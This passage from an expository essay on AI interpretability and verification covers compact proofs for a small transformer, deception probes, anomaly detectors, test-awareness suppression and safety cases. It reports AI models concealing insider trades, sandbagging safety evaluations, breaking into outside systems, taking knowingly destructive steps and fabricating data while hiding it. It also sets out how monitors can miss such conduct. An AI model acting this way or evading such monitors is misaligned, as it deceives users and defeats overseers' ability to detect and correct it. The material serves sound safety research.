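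The same control would be useful for concept vectors. If a classifier can detect legs almost as well from the activations of a random network, its success on the trained network is weak evidence of what that network has learned.

### Concepts that nobody listed

A rule check covers only the concepts and rules that its designers thought of. Schwalbe and colleagues warn that assumptions about anatomy could lead to unfair safety guarantees. For example, the rule that a pedestrian has legs may raise false alarms for a wheelchair user whose legs are under a blanket. If a developer discarded detections that raised alarms, the car would be less safe for that person. The team also built assumptions into the labels by treating hidden joints as absent and giving every leg a standard thickness relative to the person's height. It trained each concept vector only on images containing that body part, so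 training provided little information about streets without people for vectors such as "leg" and "eye".

A fixed list of concepts can also miss some that a network uses. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) collect examples of unwanted concepts that networks use, including watermarks in photographs and coloured plasters in pictures of skin cancer. They also found that the "Siberian husky" output of a network trained on ImageNet responded strongly to some snowy backgrounds. Checking the network against a rule that huskies have ears and fur would not reveal this.

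Bykov and colleagues search for unwanted concepts without starting from a list of them. For each neuron in a layer, they generate images that activate it as strongly as possible and compare how the other neurons respond to those images. Neurons that resemble no others are outliers, and in several well-known networks these often responded to unwanted features. The method scores neurons instead of inputs as outliers, and it has a similar weakness, since it can flag harmless neurons and miss harmful ones. An engineer still has to work out what each flagged neuron responds to and intervene on it to see whether the network's output depends on it.

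## A small transformer: using an explanation to shorten a proof

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reconstruct the algorithm by which a network's weights turn its input into its output. Finding a concept in the network's activations does not reveal this algorithm. Researchers usually test a reconstruction by removing the parts of the network that should not matter if the reconstruction is correct, and checking that the output hardly changes. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test, which is to use the reconstruction to prove that the network is accurate and measure how short the proof can be.

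### Finding the largest of four numbers

The team trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each network turns each number into a vector of 32 values. It then scores the four numbers and uses softmax to convert the scores into shares, called attention. Each number influences the output in proportion to its share. The last number also has a small influence that bypasses attention. The output has 64 values, one per possible answer, and the network returns the answer with the highest value. Each network has one layer, no ReLUs and only 8,320 weights. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of inputs correctly.

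Attention goes mostly to the largest number, and the network copies whatever receives attention to the output. Raising a number by one raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the input 5, 10, 11, 12, the shares are roughly 0.01%, 6%, 21% and 73%, so the network outputs 12. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the team deleted the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy changed by no more than a hundredth of a percentage point.

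### The two extremes

The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Each additional number in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64. For 20 numbers, the proof would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

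At the other extreme, a proof that the network is at least 0% accurate takes no computation, but it holds for any network and so gives no information about this one. Gross explains in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025) that researchers can also choose a point in between without understanding the network. Running it on half the inputs takes half the computation and proves an accuracy of up to 50%. An explanation is useful if it improves on this trade-off between computation and proven accuracy.

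Each of the team's proofs consists of a program that reads the network's weights and outputs a percentage, and a written argument that this percentage never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A wrong explanation can therefore make the percentage uselessly low, but not too high. The length of the proof is essentially the number of operations the program performs, and doesn't include the time researchers spend studying the network.

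### Grouping the inputs

General-purpose verifiers like those for ACAS Xu also divide a problem into cases, but they usually choose the cases without knowing what algorithm the network has learned. Gross and colleagues use the mechanism to choose their cases. Their first shortcut groups inputs by the largest number, the last number and one other.

A simplified version, which ignores position and the direct influence of the last number, shows why this is enough. Take the input 12, 7, 40, 23 and the wrong answer 39. Each number pushes the output towards 40 or towards 39, by an amount that depends on its attention score and on what it copies. Call these amounts A for 40, B for 23, x for 12 and y for 7, with positive values favouring 40. The network prefers 40 if

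A + B + x + y > 0.

Suppose the program has checked the inputs 12, 12, 40, 23 and 7, 7, 40, 23, and the network outputs 40 on both. Then A + B + 2x > 0 and A + B + 2y > 0. Adding the two inequalities and halving the result gives the inequality above, so the program doesn't need to check the mixed input. The same argument works for every other wrong answer.

There are only 89,440 combinations of a largest, a last and one other number. For each combination, the program checks a few variants and assumes the worst order of the numbers. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than running every input, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. According to Gross, this step requires only the insight that the network finds its answer by attending to a single number. The proof treats everything else as an error term.

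The computation required no longer grows exponentially with the length of the input. The team trained another 604 networks on variants of the task and used the same method to prove accuracies of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes.

### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Using more of the mechanism can shorten the proof further. A number that is ten below the largest gets about 230,000 times less attention, so it hardly matters what it would copy. The program can therefore group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them. It also bounds the last number's direct influence separately from the rest. With both changes, it only has to check combinations of two numbers instead of three.

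Bounding terms separately loses information, as in the hand example with two ReLUs. Suppose one term is 10 when the largest number is 40 and 0 when it is 41, and a second term is −9 and 1 in those cases. The sum is always 1, but adding the separate minimums gives 0 − 9 = −9. If the program first takes the first term's average value for each largest number and moves it into the second term, the minimums add up to 1. This trick doubles the accuracy proven for the networks.

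Another group of strategies avoids calculating all the attention scores. The scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that can receive attention. The rows are nearly identical, so the program approximates them all with a single list of 64 values and bounds the error.

The team combined these ideas into 102 strategies and ran them on the 151 networks. The table gives averages for six of the strategies, with operation counts rounded to a power of two.

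| Strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Group by three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Group by two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Group by two, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Group by two, approximating attention and direct influence | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with the cheapest bound on the leftover attention | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The last two strategies give up accuracy for almost no saving in total, because the team found no shortcut for the copying step.

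Researchers can estimate the average accuracy of these networks without such a proof. A test on 3,000 random inputs would typically show, with 95% confidence, that it is above 99.5%. The proof gives certainty, and it bounds each group of inputs separately. Gross points out that researchers can therefore give rare or dangerous inputs more weight without changing the proof strategy, though the resulting bound may be much worse.

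### Grading an explanation

These proofs use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. A more faithful explanation leaves out less, so it should give a tighter bound with the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues tested this by comparing networks, since the single list of attention values describes the table better in some than in others. They measured how well the list describes the table by dividing the strength of the table's main pattern by that of the next strongest. This ratio averaged about 620.

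For a given strategy, networks with a higher ratio tended to have tighter bounds. In the strategy where this trend was clearest, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds, and a network one standard deviation above the average ratio had a bound about five percentage points higher than a network one standard deviation below it. This evidence is modest because all the networks learned nearly the same algorithm. Across strategies, the relationship reverses because the team used additional understanding to shorten the proofs, which weakened the bounds, so the comparison is fair only between proofs of similar length.

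Later work applied the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of an object. A more detailed explanation again gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines networks that add numbers whose total wraps around, like hours on a clock. It criticises an earlier study for describing part of such a network by listing its result for every input. The list is accurate, but it compresses nothing and becomes infeasible for larger inputs.

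*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's internal causes, because they measure accuracy and simplicity together. A high grade is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low grade may mean either that the explanation is incomplete or that it is right about everything that matters and nobody knows how to bound the rest with little computation.

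### Small errors that add up

The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. After the team removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, the product of these remainders changed the difference between any two scores in a row by less than 1.85. Raising a number by one changes the same scores by about 7, so the noise is harmless.

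But a short proof is meant to avoid multiplying out the matrices. A method that multiplies only some of them gave an error bound of 5.7, and one that handles each matrix separately gave 97. With a standard measure of matrix size, the bound was 2,732. An error of 97 could outweigh a difference of 13 between two numbers, so the program cannot rule out that 27 gets more attention than 40. Switching to this bound lowered the network's proven accuracy from 64% to 29%.

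The bounds are loose because a worst-case proof has to allow for all the errors having the same sign. Suppose a network adds 10,000 small errors, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically around 1 in magnitude, but in the worst case it is 100. A proof that the errors nearly cancel generally has to add them up or use a pattern that makes them cancel, and noise has no such pattern.

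However, the remainders may not be pure noise. In the discussion of a companion post to the paper, the team reports that when they replaced the remainders with random numbers, the bound for the real network was about four standard deviations worse than for the random versions. This is perhaps because training favours accuracy on inputs with large maximums.

### Language models

Gross and colleagues had to design their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct them automatically with a crosscoder, an additional network that describes the activations of many layers at once as a sum of a few "features". The proof first calculates how well the model would perform if this description were exact. It then bounds the difference from the real model layer by layer:

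error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in this layer,

where K limits how strongly the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 10 and each layer adds an error of 1, the bound grows from 1 to 11,111 over five layers.

Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for an average of 30% of the total feature strength there. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 80% but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20%. The higher share makes it more reasonable for a proof to treat each neuron as responding to a single feature.

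The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The bound was informative within a single layer of neurons but uninformative for the whole model. The team found a similar trade-off between the two percentages in larger models, including one with 124 million parameters, but this does not prove anything about what those models do. So far, only toy networks like the one with 8,320 weights have informative bounds on overall performance.

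Even a tight bound for a language model would show only how well it predicts text in a dataset, not whether its answers are safe.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead builds small transformers so that a solver can check their parts. For example, the solver may prove that one part makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a stated set, or return a counterexample. The approach followed failed attempts to find suitable parts in trained models. The paper does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

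### Estimates instead of guarantees

Researchers disagree about whether proofs can ever cover large models. In 2025, Gross told Filan that he had found no fundamental obstacle. He suggested training networks further to suppress the noise, or rearranging their weights so that errors cancel systematically. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the original study, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every possible interaction between parts of a network, even incidental ones.

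ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess based on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and the guess may change when more structure is found. Mathematicians reason this way about π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its digits are zeros, but 1/10 is the natural estimate while no pattern is known. For the 10,000 small errors, a heuristic explanation would give an estimated total of around 1 instead of allowing for 100. ARC also produced such an estimate for the network that finds the largest number, following roughly the same steps as the proof that groups inputs by three numbers. The estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

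To grade heuristic explanations, ARC counts "surprise" in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p). ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that outputs "true" in all 256 cases. If each output is equally likely to be true or false, the total surprise is 256 bits. One simple explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit and reduces the total to

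1 + 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 107 bits.

A full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always true. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but the method does not require explanations to be proofs.

The default assumption is risky when rare behaviour matters most. If some unusual input made all 10,000 errors add up instead of cancelling, the total would be 100, and an estimate of 1 would be badly wrong until someone noticed the pattern. A worst-case bound would cover that input from the start. A critic in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* argues that a search for explanations would also have to account reliably for scheming, in which a model hides its aims, even though scheming may contribute nothing to the model's measured performance.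 Someone replying from ARC's side says the organisation has much clearer answers in 2026 than it had a year earlier. ARC has also struggled to define what makes a heuristic estimate trustworthy. *Research update* rejects one proposed definition because it ran into difficulties even with small, simple sets of arguments.

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as learning more about a network's outputs from its weights than from random tests. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this for simple networks with random weights. Its method estimates the average output without running the network, and is more accurate than sampling for wide networks. The paper names trained networks as a key unsolved challenge, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls the result an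 early step.

The eventual aim is to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure too rare to appear in any test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments that estimate the probability of rare outputs in transformers with one to four layers. Even very small trained networks remain difficult to explain. Researchers have yet to interpret the models in ARC's *AlgZoo*, which have fewer than 1,500 parameters.

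## Language models: reading deception and test awareness from activations

Large language models are far too large for the proofs that work on small transformers, so their developers rely mainly on tests. These tests can mislead because, unlike a pedestrian detector, a language model may behave better when the situation looks like a test, or may give a false account of what it has done. Developers therefore also look for signs of deception and test awareness in the model's activations, using much the same tool that located legs and wrists in a vision network.

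### A weighted sum and a threshold

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector of activations for each token at each layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, each vector contains 8,192 numbers. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of these numbers with a threshold. Researchers run examples of honest and deceptive text through the model and fit the weights so that the deceptive text gets higher sums.

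Suppose there are only two activations per token, with weights 2 and −1, and a response has three tokens with activations (0.5, 0.2), (1, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.3). The weighted sums are 0.8, 1.6 and 0.3, and their average is 0.9. If the threshold is 0.5, the probe flags the response. The probe adds almost no computation. In a model with 70 billion parameters, it adds 8,192 multiplications per token to the roughly 70 billion the model already performs.

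In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. One training set presented the same simple factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, so the wording of the statements could not distinguish the two cases. The other set consisted of responses to simple role-play scenarios.

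The team then tested the probes in more realistic settings. In one, the model acted as a stock trader that had traded on an inside tip and concealed this when asked. In another, it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The AUROC for telling deceptive responses from honest ones was between 96% and 99.9%, depending on the test. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes detected 95–99% of deceptive responses.

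The 1% false-alarm rate describes chat that has nothing to do with deception, so it may not hold for honest answers about an inside tip. Suppose that in one test the AUROC is 96% and the threshold detects 95% of the lies. The same threshold could flag up to 80% of the honest answers. In that worst case, the flagged honest answers all score below every detected lie, and the other honest answers score below every lie. The only pairs in the wrong order then combine a missed lie with a flagged honest answer, and they make up 5% × 80%, or 4%, of all pairs of a lie and an honest answer. An engineer who wants to monitor a trading assistant would therefore have to measure false alarms on honest conversations about trading.

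Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider probes promising for monitoring but not yet good enough to be a robust defence against deception. A probe also shows only that signs of deception can be read from the activations. As with the leg detector, this does not establish that the model's output depends on those signs.

### What a flag is worth

Even at these detection rates, most flags are false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe detects 95% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million responses include 100 deceptive ones, of which the probe flags 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest ones, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,094 flagged responses, 95 are deceptive, or about 1 in 106.

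Detecting every lie would barely raise the share of flags that are right, to 1 in 101. The false-alarm rate matters far more, and it would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 honest responses for half of the flags to be right. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate would take about 32,000 independent honest responses with no flags.

A second check can filter out some of the probe's false alarms. If it also detects 95% of lies, has a 1% false alarm rate, and makes errors independently of the probe, it leaves 90 real cases and 100 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are correct. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a short story about a con man might mislead both checks, just as a hard image can mislead both a detector and its monitor.

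OpenAI uses a two-stage arrangement of this kind. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company expanded after its agents broke into systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Classifiers check the activations at every token the model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access and similar behaviour, so the monitoring covers much more than deception. When a likely violation of a critical security boundary reaches the safety and research teams, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

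Automated investigators are hard to avoid at this scale. A person who spent half an hour on each of the 10,094 flags in the example would need about 5,000 hours. Checking every token also creates many opportunities for false alarms. At a rate of one false alarm per million tokens, a classifier could flag up to 0.1% of honest 1,000-token responses. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system adds 20% to the computation it monitors. If the classifiers are similar to linear probes, nearly all of that added computation must go to the investigators.

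Before release, developers can instead count flags over many responses, without deciding whether any single flag is right. An honest model would produce about 100 flags in 10,000 responses, give or take 10. A model that deceives in 1% of its responses would produce about 194, which is easy to notice. But a model that deceives once in 10,000 responses would produce about 101. To separate it from an honest model by two standard deviations, developers would need about 4.5 million responses, and they would also need to know the false-alarm rate to within 1% of its value.

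### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to avoid the need for examples of deception, which deception probes require, by applying outlier scoring to the model's internal reasons for an output. Researchers characterise how a model normally produces a certain kind of output, then flag any output of that kind that it produces in a different way.

Paul Christiano (2022), who founded ARC, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model has internally registered but does not report.) His example is a diamond in a vault with several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model may predict the same picture of the diamond whether the diamond will still be there or someone will tamper with the cameras. Christiano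 suggests explaining why the diamond appears in ordinary cases without tampering, and then checking whether the same explanation accounts for each new prediction. People need not be able to understand the explanation, and ARC's heuristic explanations are meant to serve this purpose.

Checking whether the usual explanation for a prediction still holds can give a different result from an ordinary outlier score. Suppose a model has three activations, for the diamond's presence, tampering and darkness, and predicts a picture of the diamond if either of the first two is 1. In ordinary cases the activations are (1, 0, 0). A night-time scene gives (1, 0, 2), which is 2 units from the ordinary cases, and a tampered scene gives (0, 1, 0), which is about 1.4 units away. A score based on distance therefore ranks the harmless night-time scene as more suspicious. But the explanation "the diamond appears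 because it is present" still holds for that scene and fails for the tampered one.

The approach can raise false alarms because people want capable models to solve problems in new ways, and the internal reasons behind a good new solution are also unusual. Commenting on Christiano's post, Vaniver argued that the typical important case looks more like a model "wanting to do things for unusual reasons".

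EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built language models that others can use to test such detectors. It trained them to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". Bob's answers are sometimes right, so checking the answers is not enough to tell which procedure the model used. The detector has to tell the two procedures apart without any labelled examples of Bob.

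*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests many detectors on models of this kind. The table gives AUROCs for one task, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The quantum entropy detectors score a whole batch of questions together by finding directions in which many of the questions deviate at once. The others score each question as it arrives. The local outlier factor compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are.

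| Base model | Detector | Average over single layers | Layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Quantum entropy | 63.0% | 81.4% |
| Meta | Quantum entropy | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral | Mahalanobis distance | 54.9% | not given |
| Meta | Mahalanobis distance | 52.5% | 53.2% |
| Mistral | Local outlier factor | 52.2% | 51.3% |
| Meta | Local outlier factor | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Meta | Local outlier factor, on attributions | 54.8% | 55.3% |

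Most of these results are close to the 50% expected by chance. The Mahalanobis distance reached 72.6% at one layer of the Mistral model, but an engineer without examples of Bob could not have known which layer to use. The last row comes closest to Christiano's idea because attributions estimate how much each part of the model contributed to the output, but they did no better than plain activations.

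This task was among the difficult ones. The paper's abstract reports that detectors can discriminate well on some tasks, but none works on all. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, also from EleutherAI, found very good performance on many tasks, but no mechanistic method consistently beat simpler ones that use only activations. Methods that evaluated a whole batch of inputs did better than those that evaluated one input at a time. Batch methods suit an audit before release better than a monitor that has to stop an action within seconds. Both probes and anomaly detectors can fail under adversarial pressure.

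### Suppressing the signs of a test

Anthropic has used models' activations before release to study how much their good behaviour in tests depends on the tests being recognisable. Its researchers look for a direction in the activations that separates tests from real use, weaken it, and repeat the tests.

Researchers can find such a direction by subtraction. Suppose the average activations are (3, 1) on prompts that look like tests and (1, 1) on prompts that look like real use. The difference, (2, 0), is then the vector for "being tested". Subtracting some multiple of it while the model runs on a test prompt gives the later layers activations closer to those from real use. Any disturbance of the activations can change behaviour, so researchers also need to compare the result with the effect of subtracting a random vector of the same length.

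Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers the model's capabilities and safety, assesses its awareness of being tested. The main result, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, is that suppressing the model's representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever sets up the model. The suppression had limited effects on other evaluations.

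Anthropic gives two interpretations of this. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than in the tests. Or asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would ask the same about a real request, and the suppression removed a useful safeguard. Mowshowitz says it should not be very hard to find out which is true. One way would be to check whether the same direction is active in recorded attempts at misuse by real users.

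The experiment may also understate the effect. According to Mowshowitz, suppression made the model mention being tested less often but had little influence on its unspoken awareness of being tested. If some of that awareness remained, the tests still differed from real use.

Anthropic had already included an experiment of this type in its card for Claude Opus 4.5, and it ran another on Opus 4.7. In Opus 4.7, suppression raised deception and important omissions slightly more than in earlier models, though Anthropic still called the effect modest. According to the card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real usage. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour but considers the trend worth watching closely.

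Internal evidence can also change how developers interpret an action they have already seen. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive steps to complete a user's task. Anthropic writes in the model's card that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware during these steps that they were transgressive. An engineer could not have distinguished this from a simple misjudgement by looking at the actions alone, and the two call for different remedies. However, the evidence still shows only what can be read from the activations. A representation of "this is forbidden" might be active because the model is about to break a rule, or because the text it has just read mentions one.

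*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates the model's test awareness, and that monitoring the model's written reasoning misses whatever the model never writes down. It adds that most of the automated evaluators come from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The paper argues that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

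### What Anthropic puts first for Opus 5.5

Anthropic led with behavioural evidence of alignment when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic calls the audit its most comprehensive alignment test and acknowledges that its alignment testing still has limits. The executive summary of the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to an August risk report for the reasons.

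The outside testing does not fill the gap on alignment. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had ten working days of access and used five tasks to examine whether the model would greatly speed up AI research. METR states that it did not attempt to assess the model's alignment in its summary.

Test awareness can affect any score based on simulated scenarios. The concern with SMIRK was that real roads would differ from the simulator, but a language model may also detect such a difference and change its behavior. An experiment that suppresses test awareness, like the one on Opus 4.6, gives a rough idea of how much an audit score might change in real use. This is a more modest goal than detecting deception directly.

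Anthropic kept the "low" rating for a newer model, Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating but complains that the card's risk assessments ultimately depend on "vibes", because Anthropic collects a lot of data and then makes an overall judgement. A safety case is supposed to spell out how the data lead to that judgement.

### Safety cases for training runs

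OpenAI wants to write such arguments before training continues as well as before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

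According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. The programs that grade a model's work should not see its written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide things from people who read that reasoning later. OpenAI also recommends tamper-proof records, stronger isolation from the internet, and live monitoring with high recall that can pause a run automatically. High recall usually means more false alarms, each of which could pause an expensive training run.

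The guidelines cover training only. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls them a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would most like to see a rule added that counts an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. He also worries about the reliance on lists. SMIRK's safety case instead used claims, numerical limits and test results that could show a claim to be false. A blocking threshold for test awareness would need the same treatment, starting with a reason for the chosen value.

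By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, and it had brought in four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their tasks. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research will assess four claims:

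- Training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These resemble the claims of a safety case much more than a list of safeguards does. The third claim depends on the fourth, since an absence of recorded attempts means little if an attempt could go unnoticed. Evidence for the fourth would need to include something like a detection rate on real attempts.

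### Amodei and Nanda

Researchers disagree about how reliable such detection can become. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is optimistic in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argues that behaviour is poor evidence about deception because misleading behaviour is what one is trying to find, and he compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. His long-term aim is an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly that interpretability will achieve this within five to ten years, and he says Anthropic's goal is for it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

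He bases this on recent progress. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or directions with a recognisable meaning, in the medium-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet. He estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more, so those found might be about 3% of the total.

Neel Nanda (2025), who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He accepts that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could fake good behaviour, and he used to agree that researchers must therefore examine its internals. He now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability does not meet either. Models represent many more concepts than they have neurons, and the tools that separate these concepts introduce their own errors.

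His most important objection is that researchers who search a model and find no mechanism for deception can't tell whether none exists or they missed it. It is also unclear how much of the model they would have to understand for the search to be complete. Outlier detection has a similar problem, because researchers can't use familiar data alone to bound the share of outliers a monitor misses.

One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another answered that existing explanations account for at most about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model they address. Another objection was that a description in terms of features can carry along information that nobody has explained, so a figure such as 99.9% might overstate how much is understood.

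The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Nanda later corrected his post to say that Amodei had not explicitly claimed that interpretability is the only reliable path. Amodei wants to use scans together with other techniques, and Nanda wants interpretability to be one of several imperfect defences, where it can catch errors that other methods miss. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he cites Anthropic's experiments on test awareness as a model for his team's work. In those experiments, simple changes to the activations worked better than complex methods.

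They also use different standards. Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, and he is talking about systems far more intelligent than people. A scan that found 90% of problems would meet Anthropic's goal for 2027 but fall well short of Nanda's standard. They disagree mainly about whether further research can close that gap. Nanda is not very confident that it can't, particularly if AI systems end up doing much of the research.

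The results so far fit the portfolio view better. Probes detected 95–99% of staged deception, while detectors built without labelled examples ranged from near chance to very good, depending on the task. Amodei's target year is close, but the test that Anthropic describes as its most comprehensive is behavioural. That could change quickly, and this evidence doesn't rule out his longer timetable.

Behavioural methods also have weaknesses. Nanda recommends having another model read the written reasoning, comparing the answers of many copies of a model, and setting traps to reveal a model's aims, but he notes that models can already detect when someone is evaluating them. A commenter on his post thought that the most worrying models might not reason in readable text. The commenter also doubted that evidence from activations alone would convince other people that a model is deceptive. This matters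 for a safety case, which is meant to convince someone outside the team.

### Too few confirmed cases

Such evidence would be more convincing if researchers could test detectors on deception that nobody had arranged. The cases used so far are mostly artificial. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used instructions, role-play and staged scenarios, and EleutherAI trained Bob's unreliable answers into its models. In an exercise that Amodei describes, one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The tools can therefore help to find a planted flaw, but a flaw that develops during ordinary training might look different in the activations.

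Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception in truly real-world situations because nobody could catch models thinking deceitful thoughts. If he is right, validating a detector on real-world deception is circular, because it requires confirmed cases that can't be confirmed without a detector.

Some natural cases have since been reported. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) covers six reports that OpenAI published in September 2026, including cases of models hiding mistakes from users. All six cases occurred during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In one, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and conceal this from the user. OpenAI stresses that the reports describe individual cases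 and do not show how often such behaviour occurs, so the base rate in the calculation of 1 flag in 106 is still a guess.

Six cases would also be too few to validate a probe. A probe that misses 39% of similar cases would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all six (0.61⁶). Showing with the same confidence that a probe misses at most 5% of cases would take about 60 independent cases without a miss.

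Disclosed cases of deception are the ones that people recognised by other means, such as a written instruction to conceal something. A probe would be most valuable for deception that leaves no such trace, but nobody has labelled examples of that. Even a false statement is hard to label as deception, because a model that reports a test as passed when it never ran the test may be lying or may have lost track of what it did. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know what the model had registered internally, which is the information the probe is supposed to provide.

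Examples of deception from older models are of limited use because a probe's weights fit the activations of one model. Researchers can run an old transcript through a new model and apply the new model's probe, but the probe then measures activations from the new model reading another model's lie, not from lying itself.
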